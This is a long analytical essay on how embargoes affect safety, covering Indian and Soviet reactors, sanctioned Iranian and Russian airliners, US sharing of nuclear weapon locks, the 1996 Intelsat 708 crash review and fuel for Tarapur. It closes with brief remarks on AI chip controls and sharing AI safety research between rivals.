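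Indian engineers finished the second Rajasthan reactor by themselves in 1981, and then built modified versions at Madras, Narora, Kakrapar and Kaiga. They started from a working Canadian design, the Candu. It also has a positive void coefficient, but a smaller one than the RBMK's, and modern Candus have two independent shutdown systems that act within seconds. Engineers can therefore manage this weakness if they take it seriously.

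### The fire at Narora

The most serious accident at an Indian power reactor began early on 31 March 1993, when two blades broke off a turbine at Narora, in Uttar Pradesh. According to *A rotten core*, Himal Southasian's review of a book by the physicist M. V. Ramana, the unbalanced turbine shook and damaged nearby pipes, escaping hydrogen caught fire, and leaking oil spread the flames through the turbine building. The whole plant lost electricity, and smoke filled the control room.

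The reactor shut down, but its fuel kept producing heat, and the staff had to use diesel-driven fire pumps to supply the steam generators with water. The blackout lasted about 17 hours. The department of atomic energy praised the plant's safety systems. India's regulator, the Atomic Energy Regulatory Board, found that the staff had taken two hours to control the fire and three more to put it out, and called the delay a "severe safety lapse", according to Down To Earth's *Narora fire*.

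The Nuclear Power Corporation, which runs the plant, denied that the reactor had come close to melting. In Frontline's *An alarmist view on nuclear safety*, it said the blades broke after only 16,000 hours of use because of large frequency swings in the northern electricity grid, which it called beyond its control. It also argued that an Indian reactor goes into a safe "subcritical mode" in a blackout. The chain reaction does stop in that mode, but the reactor still needs cooling. The staff did prevent a nuclear accident, as the operator said, but critics correctly noted that they had to use fire pumps after the plant lost its normal and backup power.

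Ramana and other critics say the operator had a warning. The Indian state company BHEL had built the turbine to a design from the British manufacturer GEC. According to these critics, GEC told BHEL in 1989 that similar blades had cracked in other countries, and BHEL prepared a modification, but the Nuclear Power Corporation did not use it until after the fire. The government's statements are consistent with this account but don't prove it. In July 1993, four months after the fire, the government told the Lok Sabha (1993) that both Narora units would get blades of an improved design before they restarted. Such a design was therefore available soon after the fire, and perhaps before it. The operator's explanation could also be true, since weak blades would presumably fail sooner on an unstable grid.

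If the critics are right, the embargo did not stop the warning, because steam turbines are ordinary power-station equipment that GEC could discuss with an Indian customer. India also had plenty of its own experience with blade failures. Nuclear Engineering International's *Dealing with turbine blade failures in India* reports many at Rajasthan and Madras, with outages of one to 22 months. The Rajasthan turbines came from Canadian and British companies in the 1960s, before India's isolation.

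The need to separate safety cables had also been public knowledge for years. A fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama in 1975 disabled many safety systems at once because their cables ran close together, and American regulators then required plants to separate them. Critics of the Indian programme say that Narora's main and backup cables still shared a route without adequate fire barriers. The government's answer also listed turbine fires at nuclear plants in the United States, Spain, Canada and Taiwan. The 1989 fire at Vandellòs in Spain was so serious that the plant never reopened.

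### The dome at Kaiga and the list of 1995

In May 1994 the inner containment dome of the first reactor at Kaiga, in Karnataka, split into layers during construction, and more than 100 tonnes of concrete fell. The plant had no fuel yet, so no radiation escaped, but several workers were injured. The operator says that a stringent design review followed. The engineers' lack of foreign advice may not explain the failure, because the dome of the Crystal River plant in Florida also split into layers during construction, in 1976, even though its builders could consult the whole American nuclear industry.

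A. Gopalakrishnan headed the regulatory board from 1993 to 1996. In 1995 the board listed about 130 safety problems at Indian nuclear installations and gave top priority to about 95. He later said that official committees had identified many of these problems after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and that the department had not dealt with them. If so, Indian engineers had heard about the foreign accidents and worked out what they meant for their own plants. Gopalakrishnan blamed the board's lack of independence. The board reported to the Atomic Energy Commission, whose chairman also ran the department that owned the power plants.

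India was never as cut off from other operators as from suppliers. It belonged to the IAEA throughout and accepted inspections of the material at its imported reactors. Its operator joined WANO and received peer reviews while most trade restrictions were still in force, and later exchanged safety information with other Candu owners. An IAEA team first reviewed the operation of an Indian power plant in 2012, four years after the waiver. The wait was partly India's choice, since governments have to invite such teams.

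The operator can point to a strong record in other respects. No Indian power reactor has melted down, and in 2018 the first Kaiga reactor set a then world record by running for 962 days without stopping. This shows good maintenance but is weaker evidence of how the staff would cope with a rare emergency. Critics cite smaller failures, such as in 2009, when somebody put radioactive heavy water into a drinking-water cooler at Kaiga. The regulator said that two workers' doses would slightly exceed its annual limit of 30 millisieverts, and that there was no cause for concern. *Safety First kaiga and Other Nuclear Stories* (2017), published by the Indian anti-nuclear coalition CNDP, complains that the authorities released almost no information after that.

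### Comparing the two lines

In 1954 the Soviet Union became the first country to supply a public grid with nuclear electricity, but it was more than a decade late in adopting full containments. India fell much further behind in reactor size. Canada had a Candu of about 500 megawatts running at Pickering in 1971, and India's first reactor of that size started up in 2005. India's small grids were one reason to keep building smaller units, but doing all the engineering alone must also have slowed it down.

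No Western country built a power reactor like the Soviet RBMK, so foreign operators had little experience that applied to its rods or its huge core. India's reactors stayed close to the Canadian original, so much of what Candu operators learned was relevant to them.

The Soviet safety record is more informative than the Indian one. Five large power reactors have melted down worldwide in about 20,000 reactor-years, or one per 4,000. At that rate, fewer than 0.1 meltdowns would be expected in the roughly 300 reactor-years India had accumulated by 2008. India's lack of a meltdown is therefore weak evidence about whether its reactors were safer or less safe than others. The RBMKs had run for fewer than 100 reactor-years when Chernobyl exploded, and two had already suffered fuel damage, at Leningrad in 1975 and at Chernobyl's first unit in 1982. One disaster could still be bad luck, but the RBMK's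 known defects make that explanation unconvincing.

Accidents at Indian reactors were much more public than those at Soviet ones. Within weeks of the Narora fire, a magazine reported the regulator's criticisms, and parliament's Standing Committee on Energy included a section on the fire in its report for 1993–94. Nobody in the Soviet Union could have read anything similar about Leningrad in 1976. But the Indian government refused to publish the 1995 list, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal in 2004.

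## What happens to safety when a country keeps using technology it can no longer get serviced?

Iranian and Russian airlines have kept flying Boeing and Airbus aircraft after losing the manufacturers' support, whereas the Soviet Union and India mostly ran reactors that their own engineers had built. An airliner needs parts, updated manuals and defect warnings from its manufacturer for decades, so an embargo can make it more dangerous long after the airline bought it. Embargoes have weakened flight safeguards in both Iran and Russia. It is much harder to tell whether they have caused more crashes, partly because airlines have often grounded aircraft they could not repair.

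### Iran's ageing fleet

The United States imposed comprehensive sanctions on Iran in 1995. American companies could no longer sell aircraft, engines or parts to Iranian airlines, and foreign companies could not resell most American parts to them or fit those parts during maintenance. The rules allowed case-by-case licences for safety. But in *Continuity of the United States Trade Embargo on the Civil Aviation* (2006), a paper for an international conference, Iran complained that American officials would consider licences only for American-made aircraft, and that the exception hardly worked even for those.

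In April 2005 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation safety standards, sent independent experts to Iran for six days. According to Iran's paper, they concluded that the embargo had harmed safety, and gave several examples:

- Washington had refused Boeing a licence to modify the struts on five 747 freighters. The experts expected the airline to fly them anyway.
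- The approach radars at Tehran and Shiraz had only one working channel out of two, for lack of American parts.
- Some American manufacturers had stopped sending service bulletins, which tell airlines about defects and how to fix them.
- Iranian pilots could not use an American company's simulators abroad, so all training and checks on one type of jet had stopped.

Iran wanted the sanctions lifted, and it chose which findings to quote. FlightGlobal gives the same account of the radars and the service bulletins, and adds that the radar problem also put 23 foreign airlines at risk. The findings are mostly about hazards. The only accident in Iran's summary involved an old Boeing 707 whose landing gear broke in April 2005, killing a child, and the summary does not connect the failure to any particular missing part.

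A crash rate would be better evidence, but it requires a reliable count of flights. Mohammad Mohammadi-Bakhsh, as head of Iran's aviation authority, once credited the country's engineers with 6 million flights without incident in nearly four years, or more than 4,000 a day. Russia's 11 largest airlines have 673 aircraft, and each would have to fly six times a day to reach that number. Iran's fleet is much smaller, so the figure probably includes foreign aircraft crossing Iranian airspace, and it can't be used to calculate a crash rate for Iranian airlines.

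Individual crashes show a mix of causes. In July 2009 metal fatigue broke a disc in an engine of a Caspian Airlines Tu-154, and all 168 people on board died. In January 2011 an Iran Air Boeing 727, more than 35 years old, crashed near Urmia in bad weather. Iranian investigators mainly blamed the weather and the crew's response to it, but also cited the aircraft's old systems and the lack of a suitable simulator. In February 2018 an Aseman Airlines ATR 72 hit a mountain, and investigators mainly blamed the crew, who had descended too low.

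Three crashes can't show what share of the danger comes from age, maintenance or crew error, and these causes aren't independent. An embargo that keeps pilots out of simulators can contribute to crew error. An embargo can also affect aircraft it doesn't cover. Iran relied on Soviet-built aircraft partly because it could not buy Western ones, and *Flying coffins*, a 2009 opinion piece, points out that parts for them became scarce when their manufacturers lost government funding after the Soviet collapse. However, Khanlari, who is critical of the sanctions, acknowledges that officials often deny that sanctions are the main cause of crashes.

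Iran's regulator may not have been unusually weak. In Tasnim's *Iran among Top 10 Countries in Observing Flight Safety Standards*, the head of the aviation authority said that ICAO inspectors had found deficiencies of 14.29% in Iran, against an average of 15.08% for 155 countries. Such audits mainly test whether a country has the right rules and inspectors, so a country with very old aircraft can still do fairly well.

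Iran's aircraft are very old. In December 2025 Iran International cited a report that put their average age at about 28 years and said that about 60% of passenger aircraft were out of service. Airlines take parts from some aircraft to keep others flying. INSS (2025), from an Israeli security institute, describes smuggling of parts and whole aircraft. It also notes that Iran tried to buy from Airbus and other manufacturers immediately after the 2015 nuclear deal, which suggests that sanctions, more than a lack of interest, had kept the fleet old.

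### How Russia's aircraft lost their certificates

In February 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the European Union banned the supply of aircraft, parts, repairs and inspections to Russia. It gave leasing companies until 28 March to end their contracts. The United States also restricted exports of aircraft and parts.

Many of the Western aircraft in Russia belonged to foreign leasing companies, which had registered them in Bermuda or Ireland. The country of registration is responsible for certifying that an aircraft is fit to fly. Bermuda had handed some day-to-day oversight to Russia under an agreement that international law allows, but it still issued the certificates. On 12 March it suspended them all. The Bermuda Civil Aviation Authority's *International Sanctions Press Statement* (2022) explained that the sanctions had left the authority "unable to confidently approve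 these aircraft as being airworthy". For aircraft already in the air, the suspension took effect on landing. Ireland also withdrew certificates, reportedly because its officials could no longer reach the aircraft, according to the Canadian Bar Association's *Unlawful Seizure*.

Russia added the aircraft to its own register without waiting for Bermuda to remove them from the Bermudian one. The Insider counted more than 500 such transfers. Russian officials argued that this let their own authority check and certify the aircraft, according to The Royal Gazette's *Bermuda, Russia in 'tug of war' over aircraft supervision*. But an aircraft can't be validly registered in two countries at once. In June 2022 ICAO issued a "significant safety concern" about Russia, and it made the warning public that September with the problem still unresolved. ICAO (2022) said dual registration raised doubts about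 whether an aircraft's airworthiness certificate was valid internationally.

Russia called ICAO's warning political. Its *ICAO Policies and Procedures for Assigning the Significant Safety Concern Status (SSC)* (2025) pointed out that ICAO had not inspected the country before issuing the warning. ICAO's last full audit, in 2014–15, had found that Russia met 80.69% of the requirements for safety oversight. Russia is right that the warning concerned legal responsibility and did not show that any particular aircraft was unfit. But the 2014–15 audit is also poor evidence of how well Russia can maintain Western aircraft without their manufacturers' support.

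Withdrawing an aircraft's certificate also takes away the inspectors and data that supported it. While Bermuda certified the aircraft, it had a legal reason to ask for maintenance records and send inspectors. The owners wanted the records too, because an aircraft without them loses much of its value. Bermuda suspended the certificates partly because it had already lost much of this access, and the suspension made the loss harder to reverse. Indian reactor operators, by contrast, continued to receive foreign peer reviewers during the nuclear embargo. Manufacturers presumably lose information as well, since they learn about defects from airlines' reports and now receive much less data on several hundred aircraft.

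### Grounded aircraft and the accident record

By the summer of 2026, the 11 airlines that carry more than 90% of Russia's passengers had 130 of their 673 aircraft out of service, according to HNonline.sk's *V Rusku je každé piate lietadlo uzemnené* (2026), citing the Russian newspaper Kommersant. That is about 19%, twice the normal rate, according to Euronews' *Russia asks Vietnam for planes as seized Western fleet falls apart* (2026). Russia had asked Vietnam to lease it aircraft with crews and maintenance, but any Vietnamese airline that agreed would risk sanctions.

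Sanctions have affected Russian airlines very unevenly. The Moscow Times' *Fleet Groundings Mount at Several Russian Airlines as Sanctions Strain Maintenance* (2026) reports that the state-controlled Aeroflot Group kept most of its fleet flying, while nearly 30% of the other large airlines' aircraft stood idle. S7, the largest private airline, had about 32% of its fleet out of service, mainly because of engine problems on its Airbus jets. Airlines with many newer Western aircraft have struggled most, so a fleet's age is a poor guide to how much an embargo will hurt it.

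Grounded aircraft also supply parts. Litnarovych's *Russia Promotes Boeing Rival While Keeping Fleet Flying by Dismantling Aircraft* cites Ukraine's foreign intelligence service as saying that Russia keeps its fleet flying by dismantling aircraft. Ukraine has an interest in saying so, but the practice is common wherever parts are scarce. It isn't necessarily dangerous, and it is less risky than using smuggled parts with forged papers. A part from an aircraft of the same model is at least genuine, and if its records are intact, mechanics know how long it has been in use. But taking parts from other aircraft uses up a fixed stock, so the fleet shrinks.

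The official accident record looks normal. Russia's paper for ICAO gives an average of 1.6 accidents per million departures of transport aircraft in 2020–24, against 2.0 for ICAO's member states. However, the average includes two years before the sanctions, and it comes from a government arguing that its aircraft are safe. It is also based on few accidents. Russian airlines carry somewhat over 100 million passengers a year, which suggests roughly a million departures and therefore about five accidents every three years. If the sanctions had raised the rate by half, there would have been about seven in the same period, a difference too small to distinguish reliably from chance.

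Later evidence is less systematic. In July 2025 an Angara Airlines An-24 crashed in the Amur region, killing 48 people, but the plane was Soviet-built and nearly 50 years old, so the crash is weak evidence about Western aircraft flown without Western parts. *Russia Is Betting on the MC-21 to Reverse Its Aviation Decline* (Roslyakov, 2026) reports that industry insiders believed Russia had so far avoided a safety crisis, though they expected the fleet to keep shrinking. Wear accumulates, so a few good years don't rule out a later rise in accidents.

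### Replacing the Western parts

Russia's long-term answer is to build its own airliners, but its two main models relied heavily on Western parts. The Superjet, a regional jet, had a Russo-French engine. In March 2023 six airlines complained of a shortage of spark plugs for that engine, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia may suspend SSJ100 planes operation due to spark plug deficit* (2023). The larger MC-21, a rival to the Airbus A320 and Boeing 737, first flew in 2017 with American engines. Russia certified the American-engined version in December 2021, and Fortune's *War is latest setback for Russia's answer to the Boeing 737 Max* (2022) reported that Aeroflot was due to receive its first MC-21 in 2022.

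After the sanctions, the manufacturer of the MC-21 had to replace the engines, electronics and many other systems in an aircraft that was almost ready for production, and repeat much of the testing. RFE/RL reports that the changes added about 6 tonnes and cut the aircraft's range from 5,100 to 3,830 kilometres. Interfax's *MC-21 certification expected at end of 2026* (2025) reports that five of more than 200 systems still had to be replaced in October 2025. They included the anti-icing, collision-avoidance and weather-radar systems, which all directly affect safety.

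The Superjet also needed a new engine, the PD-8, which was flying on a test aircraft by the time Interfax published *Supply of SJ-100 aircraft with Russian-made PD-8 engine to begin* (2025). The first two production engines arrived in August 2026, according to Карпенко's *Импортозамещенный SJ-100 может быть сертифицирован в I квартале 2027 года* (2026). Yet officials have repeatedly postponed certification of both aircraft. *Росавиация назвала сроки сертификации самолета МС-21* (РИА Новости, 2026) gives the latest date for the MC-21.

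| When officials spoke | All-Russian Superjet | All-Russian MC-21 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Certified by the end of 2025 (Interfax) | |
| October 2025 | | Certified at the end of 2026 (Interfax) |
| April 2026 | Certified in August 2026 (Interfax) | Certified in October 2026 (Interfax) |
| September 2026 | Certified in early 2027 (Карпенко) | Certified in mid-2027 (РИА Новости) |

The MC-21 had made just over 60% of its certification flights by November 2026, according to Коммерсантъ's *Самолет МС-21 выполнил более 60% полетов по программе сертификации* (2026). Russia had planned to supply 270 MC-21s and 142 Superjets by 2030 (www1.ru, 2025). Aeroflot now expects its first eight MC-21s at the end of 2027, ten more in 2028 and another 90 between 2029 and 2032, according to Interfax's *Aeroflot expects to receive 90 MC-21 aircraft under 2nd contract with UAC* (2026). That makes the first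 deliveries more than five years late, although the programme was already behind schedule before the war.

The delays are mildly reassuring about safety, because a regulator under pressure from the Kremlin could have certified the aircraft sooner. But outsiders can't check the tests. The original Superjet received European certification in 2012, after European engineers reviewed its design. No independent regulator has verified the new MC-21's performance figures, according to Aero Corner's *Russia’s First Production-Standard MC-21-310 Makes Its Maiden Flight*.

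### Who is responsible for the danger?

Iran argues that the sanctions endanger passengers and violate the 1944 Chicago Convention, the treaty that established ICAO. The 2005 experts wanted safeguards to guarantee a minimum level of safety, whatever the reason for the sanctions. Their strongest example is the radar, because a faulty one also endangers foreign passengers, whose governments may have no part in the dispute.

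Supporters of sanctions can reply that nobody forces an airline to fly an unfit aircraft. Iran Air grounded almost a third of its Airbus fleet when it could not get parts, according to Avionews' *Iran Air grounded five aircraft*, and S7 has done much the same. On this view, an embargo reduces the number of flights a country can run, and it leads to deaths only if the airlines or their regulator allow unfit aircraft to fly.

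Grounding aircraft works well for defects that the airline knows about. It fails when the manufacturer has discovered a crack or a software fault and the airline never receives the bulletin, because the airline has no reason to ground the aircraft. Regulators are also under pressure to keep aircraft flying, especially to remote towns with few other connections. The governments imposing the embargo could remove much of the hidden danger by letting safety bulletins through, which would give away far less than supplying engines would. The airline and its regulator would still decide whether to fly an aircraft with a known fault.

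### Why AI models are different

Aviation is a weak guide to how chip controls affect AI systems already in use. An airliner wears out as it flies, but a trained AI model needs no spare parts, and its owner can copy it and run it for years without a supplier's help. The chips it runs on do eventually fail. Losing them mostly reduces how much AI a country can run, much as grounding aircraft reduces how many people it can fly, and doesn't make the remaining models behave less safely.

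The closer parallel is with service bulletins, because developers keep finding new ways to make released models misbehave, and a developer who never hears of them may leave a dangerous flaw in place. Chip controls don't directly block such warnings, though political hostility might. AI developers also have no equivalent of Bermuda's certificates to lose, because no foreign authority has to approve a model before its developer can run it at home.

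## Can safety knowledge be shared with a country under embargo?

The United States has shared safety knowledge with its main rival even about nuclear weapons, the technology it guards most closely. But it has mostly shared simple ideas, or equipment that has little to do with how a weapon works. Detailed help is harder to give because explaining how to stop a complicated machine from failing often reveals how to make it work better.

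### Coded locks for nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a coded lock in or on a nuclear weapon. Commanders keep the code from the people who handle the weapon, so a thief or a pilot acting without orders can't set it off. The earliest models were little more than locks on the weapon's control and firing systems. Later ones encrypt some of the firing instructions, so bypassing the lock isn't enough to detonate the weapon. Some weapons also disable themselves, without a nuclear explosion, if anyone tampers with them.

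The locks began as a way to control American bombs stationed with allies. At the end of 1960, members of Congress toured NATO bases and were alarmed to find allied aircraft carrying American nuclear bombs with very few Americans guarding them. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe. That December, John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks publicly at an arms control conference in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The administration wanted the Soviets to hear about them because a Soviet officer who fired a missile without orders could start a war neither government wanted.

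The disclosure carried little risk. Soviet engineers learned from it that such a lock was possible and worth having, and they could design one for their own weapons without any information about American warheads. Soviet forces eventually used coded locks, but it is hard to tell how much the disclosure contributed.

The New York Times reported in 2007 that the Clinton administration, by contrast, had declined in the 1990s to share nuclear weapon locks with China for fear of revealing too much about American weapons. By then the locks were much more closely integrated with the warhead, so explaining a lock meant explaining part of the warhead.

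The administration did let the American weapons laboratories work with their Chinese counterparts on less sensitive subjects. From the mid-1990s they discussed how to verify arms control agreements, and how to guard and count nuclear material to prevent theft. According to *China* (Kan, 2003), a report for the US Congress, American intelligence and a congressional committee confirmed in spring 1999 that China had obtained secret information about American nuclear weapons. The scandal ended the exchanges that year, although they had dealt with other subjects.

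Civilian contacts lasted longer. Siegfried Hecker (2026), who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory until 1997, recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that China came late to nuclear power and to civil nuclear safety and security, and was eager to learn. Brandt and Hecker (2023), in *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*, describe a Stanford University programme that worked with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020, partly on protection against nuclear terrorism. The American and Chinese governments also opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016. Strategic competition has since derailed the official work, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that co-hosted a meeting of experts from both countries at the centre in July 2026.

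Pakistan was a harder case, because after the attacks of September 2001 American officials feared that terrorists might steal one of its weapons. The New York Times reported that the United States had spent almost $100 million on helicopters, night-vision goggles, nuclear detectors, training and other help to keep the arsenal secure. The United States did not provide the locks. Some officials again worried about revealing American designs, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty was also an obstacle, because it forbids the recognised nuclear powers, which do not include Pakistan, to help any other country acquire nuclear weapons. Pakistani officials suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden switch that would let Washington disable their weapons. They also wouldn't show the Americans where some of the equipment went, which made it difficult to check whether the programme worked.

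### Why some transfers succeed

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, tried to explain these differences in his 2024 article "Keep your enemies safer", which compared American dealings with the Soviet Union, China, Pakistan and post-Soviet Russia. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises his main finding as being that what two sides can share depends on how complex the technology is and how much they trust each other. A government can pass on a simple safety method in a speech, but sharing a complex one requires close technical cooperation. Each side then risks exposing sensitive information, so neither will start without a good deal of trust.

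The reason is tacit knowledge, the skill people gain by doing a job and can't fully write down. An engineer fitting a modern lock has to know which circuits it should interrupt, how the warhead behaves when a part fails, and which shortcuts a clever thief would try. Much of this is specific to one weapon, and the people who know it best may never have written it down. The Soviet engineers who copied IBM's computers from manuals had a similar problem with circuits and manufacturing. The two sides' engineers have to work together to pass on tacit knowledge, preferably on the recipient's own equipment, and a suspicious government doesn't want that.

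Earlier contact between experts helped the United States and Russia cooperate on warhead safety in the 1990s. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists had measured underground nuclear tests at each other's test sites. When the Soviet Union collapsed, many of the people responsible for the two arsenals already knew one another. The two governments signed an agreement on warhead safety and security in December 1994, and the Americans supplied equipment such as armoured blankets and safer railway wagons for moving warheads. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws a similar lesson from nuclear weapon locks, that experts who have dealt with each other before can make later cooperation possible.

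Ding's explanation fits the cases well, but there are only a few, and politics could explain much of the same pattern. Russia in the 1990s was weak, fairly friendly and full of poorly guarded warheads, so Washington had more reason to help it and less to fear than with China, a rising rival. Trust between scientists also depends partly on relations between their governments, as the end of the Chinese exchanges showed. The Soviet case is the strongest evidence that complexity matters independently of politics, because the United States disclosed the simple lock within two months of the Cuban missile crisis, when political trust was very low.

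Sharing also doesn't guarantee that the recipient will use what it learns. Britain, America's closest nuclear partner, never fitted coded locks to its main air-dropped bomb.

### The crash of Intelsat 708

The case of a Chinese rocket shows what can happen when engineers share complex safety knowledge without permission. On 15 February 1996, a Long March 3B tipped over as it left the launch pad at Xichang and crashed into a hillside 22 seconds later. The explosion destroyed a nearby village and an American-built satellite, Intelsat 708. Chinese officials reported six deaths, but other accounts say about 100 people died.

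Long March rockets carrying American-built satellites had now failed three times in 38 months. Insurers had paid out almost $500 million for the earlier Chinese failures. They refused to cover the next launch until outside experts had reviewed the Chinese investigation. Wah Lim, a senior vice president at Loral, which had built the satellite, agreed to chair the review. His committee included engineers from Loral and its competitor Hughes, as well as two Europeans. Loral's president later said he had approved Lim's role because of serious safety problems at the launch site.

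The Chinese investigators had blamed a broken wire in the guidance platform, which measures the rocket's orientation. They believed the break was in the inner one of the platform's several moving frames. In its report, the committee pointed out that this did not explain all the data the rocket had transmitted before it crashed. The committee identified two other possible faults, one of them in another part called the follow-up frame, and recommended testing all three explanations.

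The committee's secretary faxed the report to China on 10 May. About ten days later, Chinese engineers began testing the follow-up frame. They found that joints between gold and aluminium wiring inside an amplifier had deteriorated, so the amplifier had stopped sending current to the frame. They abandoned their original explanation and eventually announced 44 corrective actions, including throwing away the remaining amplifiers from the same batch.

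No American official had licensed any of this. Around the time of the crash, Loral had received licences for two other Chinese launches that specifically ruled out discussing technical data about launch failures. American companies could put their satellites on Chinese rockets, but they needed separate permission to help find out why the rockets crashed. In May an export analyst at the Pentagon read about the report in a trade newspaper and raised the alarm, and the US government ordered the companies to stop before a third round of meetings.

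Years later, in January 2002, Loral agreed to a $20 million penalty, including $6 million to improve its own compliance with export rules, without admitting or denying the charges. In March 2003 Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled for $32 million, according to a State Department notice published by SpaceNews (2003). Their settlement also covered charges over Hughes's investigation of a Chinese launch failure in 1995, even though a Commerce Department official had approved the release of Hughes's findings. Kan reports that the official gave this approval without consulting the State Department or the Pentagon, both of which later objected.

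In its agreement with the U.S. Department of State, Loral accepted that the government may control a "defense service" to foreigners even when all the information in it is public. In the department's view, an American can give a foreigner an encyclopaedia article without a licence, but an experienced engineer who uses the same article to guide a technical discussion may need one. The rule makes sense if tacit knowledge is what matters, because the engineer contributes by knowing which public fact applies to the problem. Under this rule, a safety expert can't avoid the law simply by sticking to published material.

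### Why a safer launcher is also a better missile

A satellite launcher and a long-range missile are largely the same machine. Kan explains that the boosters of China's Long March rockets also serve as its CSS-3 and CSS-4 intercontinental missiles, and that the same state corporation oversaw both. The same bad joint could crash a satellite launcher into a village or make a warhead miss its target, so an engineer who learns to fix it in one can fix it in the other.

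The method of finding the fault is more valuable than the repair, because replacing one amplifier helps only the rockets that contain it. Engineers who learn to list every possible fault, compare each with the flight data and test those that remain can use the method on any rocket they build. In 1998 a team from several American agencies said this was its main technical concern, because Western diagnostic methods could make Chinese missiles more reliable. The team thought the Long March guidance system was unlikely to be used in future Chinese missiles, but the technical expert for a House committee disagreed and considered it light and compact enough for a mobile missile.

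American agencies also disagreed about how much harm the review had done. The CIA found no significant transfer of missile technology, while the Pentagon believed that the committee had very likely led the Chinese to the real cause of the crash. Loral denied this and said the Chinese had found the defective joint themselves. The timing favours the Pentagon's view, since the Chinese had rejected the follow-up frame as an explanation during the Beijing meetings and began testing it soon after they received the report. But they might have found the cause a little later anyway, because the unexplained flight data would still have pointed to the frame.

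According to Kan, China reported 27 successful space launches in a row from October 1996 to the end of 2002, after a series of costly failures. American advice may have helped, but Chinese engineers had already listed ten measures to improve production before the committee first met.

Some of the committee's advice had no obvious military use. The committee was "very concerned" about safety at the launch site and urged the Chinese to draw up a proper plan for protecting people there. Moving villagers out of a rocket's path, for example, does not make a missile more accurate. Nobody asked the American government for a license to share this advice, although it could have granted one while forbidding any discussion of guidance.

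Controls became stricter after the scandal. According to the U.S. House Select Committee's *U.S. Export Policy Toward the PRC*, Congress moved the licensing of commercial satellites from the Commerce Department back to the State Department because of concerns about technology transfer. Kan adds that further sanctions over China's missile exports had blocked satellite exports to China since September 2001, and that as of October 2003 China had made no commercial satellite launches since 2000. This probably also reduced what outsiders could learn about Chinese launches. Insurers could demand an explanation of the 1996 crash because China wanted foreign customers, and they lost that influence when the customers stopped coming.

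### An exception for safety, and fuel for Tarapur

An embargo can avoid some of these problems with a safety exception, which allows safety help while blocking everything else. Countries that export nuclear technology coordinate their controls through the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Since 1992 its members have agreed to supply most countries outside the recognised nuclear powers only if the buyer accepts international inspections, known as safeguards, at all its nuclear facilities. India did not qualify because it kept some of its facilities closed to inspectors.

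The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Part 1 Guidelines* allow exceptions when a supply is "essential for the safe operation of existing facilities" and those facilities are under safeguards. The supplier should inform the other members and, if appropriate, consult them. But the clause doesn't specify who decides what is essential, and it gives the other members no veto.

Russia used the exception to sell fuel for the two American-built reactors at Tarapur, which were under safeguards. Interfax reported that Russia had agreed to supply fuel for their "safe operation", according to the Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington. When the fuel arrived in early 2001, the US State Department's deputy spokesman called the shipment a violation of Russia's commitments, because India had not put all its facilities under safeguards (Reeker, 2001, *U.S. Deeply Regrets Russian Shipment of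 Uranium Fuel to India*). The Arms Control Association reported that the United States and other suppliers called on Russia to cancel the arrangement, while Russia insisted that the exception covered it.

Russia's argument was weak on engineering grounds. A reactor that runs out of fresh fuel can shut down, and its used fuel then needs cooling but no new uranium. India needed the fuel mainly to keep generating electricity. Russia could perhaps have argued that operators short of fuel might keep old fuel in the reactor too long, but the safest response would be to shut the reactor down. A replacement pump or a warning about cracked pipes would have fitted the exception much better.

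Russia was also trying to sell India two new reactors, at Kudankulam in the south. It couldn't call those essential to the safety of an existing plant, so it relied on a different exception. An earlier version of the guidelines, published by the IAEA, exempted contracts made by 3 April 1992, and Russia cited a 1988 agreement. American officials replied that the two sides had not signed a formal contract by the 1992 cutoff. Because Russia used two different exceptions for the same customer, other suppliers must have found it harder to believe that safety was its main concern at Tarapur.

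The dispute returned in 2006, after the United States had itself promised to seek civil nuclear trade with India. In March, India said that Russia had again approached the suppliers' group under the safety exception. India's *Response of Official Spokesperson of the Ministry of External Affairs* (2006) added that Washington knew how urgently Tarapur needed fuel, but that American law prevented it from supplying any. An official at Russia's nuclear agency also defended the sale as a safety measure, according to Rediff's *Russia to supply N-fuel for Tarapur* (2006). This time the American objection was mainly about timing, and neither government's position depended much on the condition of the reactors. A State Department spokesman said Russia should wait until India had met its obligations under the new deal with the United States, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

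The Tarapur case is almost the reverse of Iran's experience with aircraft parts, where the government imposing the embargo decided what counted as safety. At Tarapur, a government that wanted to sell decided for itself, and other members thought it had interpreted the rule too broadly. A safety exception would be more useful if it listed in advance what it covered, or if technical experts with no interest in the sale made the decision.

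### Three conditions for sharing

These cases suggest that sharing works best when the donor can separate the safety knowledge from the capability it wants to deny, the recipient trusts the help, and the law clearly allows it.

| Case | Separable from capability? | Trusted by the recipient? | Legal? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of coded locks, Soviet Union, 1962 | Yes | Little trust needed | Yes | Freely disclosed |
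| Warhead security, Russia, 1990s | Mostly | Yes, after years of contact | Yes, by agreement | Extensive help |
| Coded locks, China, 1990s | Hardly | Never tested | Not without special approval | Refused |
| Arsenal security, Pakistan, after 2001 | Guards and detectors, yes; locks, hardly | Partly | Not for locks | Equipment and training only |
| Intelsat 708 review, China, 1996 | Launch-site safety, yes; guidance, no | Yes | Not without a licence | Shared, then punished |
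| Fuel for Tarapur, India, 2001 | No | Yes | Disputed | Supplied over objections |

The conditions can conflict. The recipient wants to know exactly how a lock or a repair works before trusting it, but the more the donor explains, the less it can withhold. Simple ideas avoid this problem, but capable engineers could often have thought of them without help. The knowledge that would help them most, such as how to diagnose a failure they have misunderstood, tends to be hard to share without also sharing capability.

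### What could AI developers share?

AI safety research raises the same problem. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) examines the risk that joint work will advance a rival's capabilities, expose sensitive information or give the rival chances to do harm. It notes that American and Chinese researchers already cooperate on AI, including on safety, and concludes that the risk depends on the area of research.

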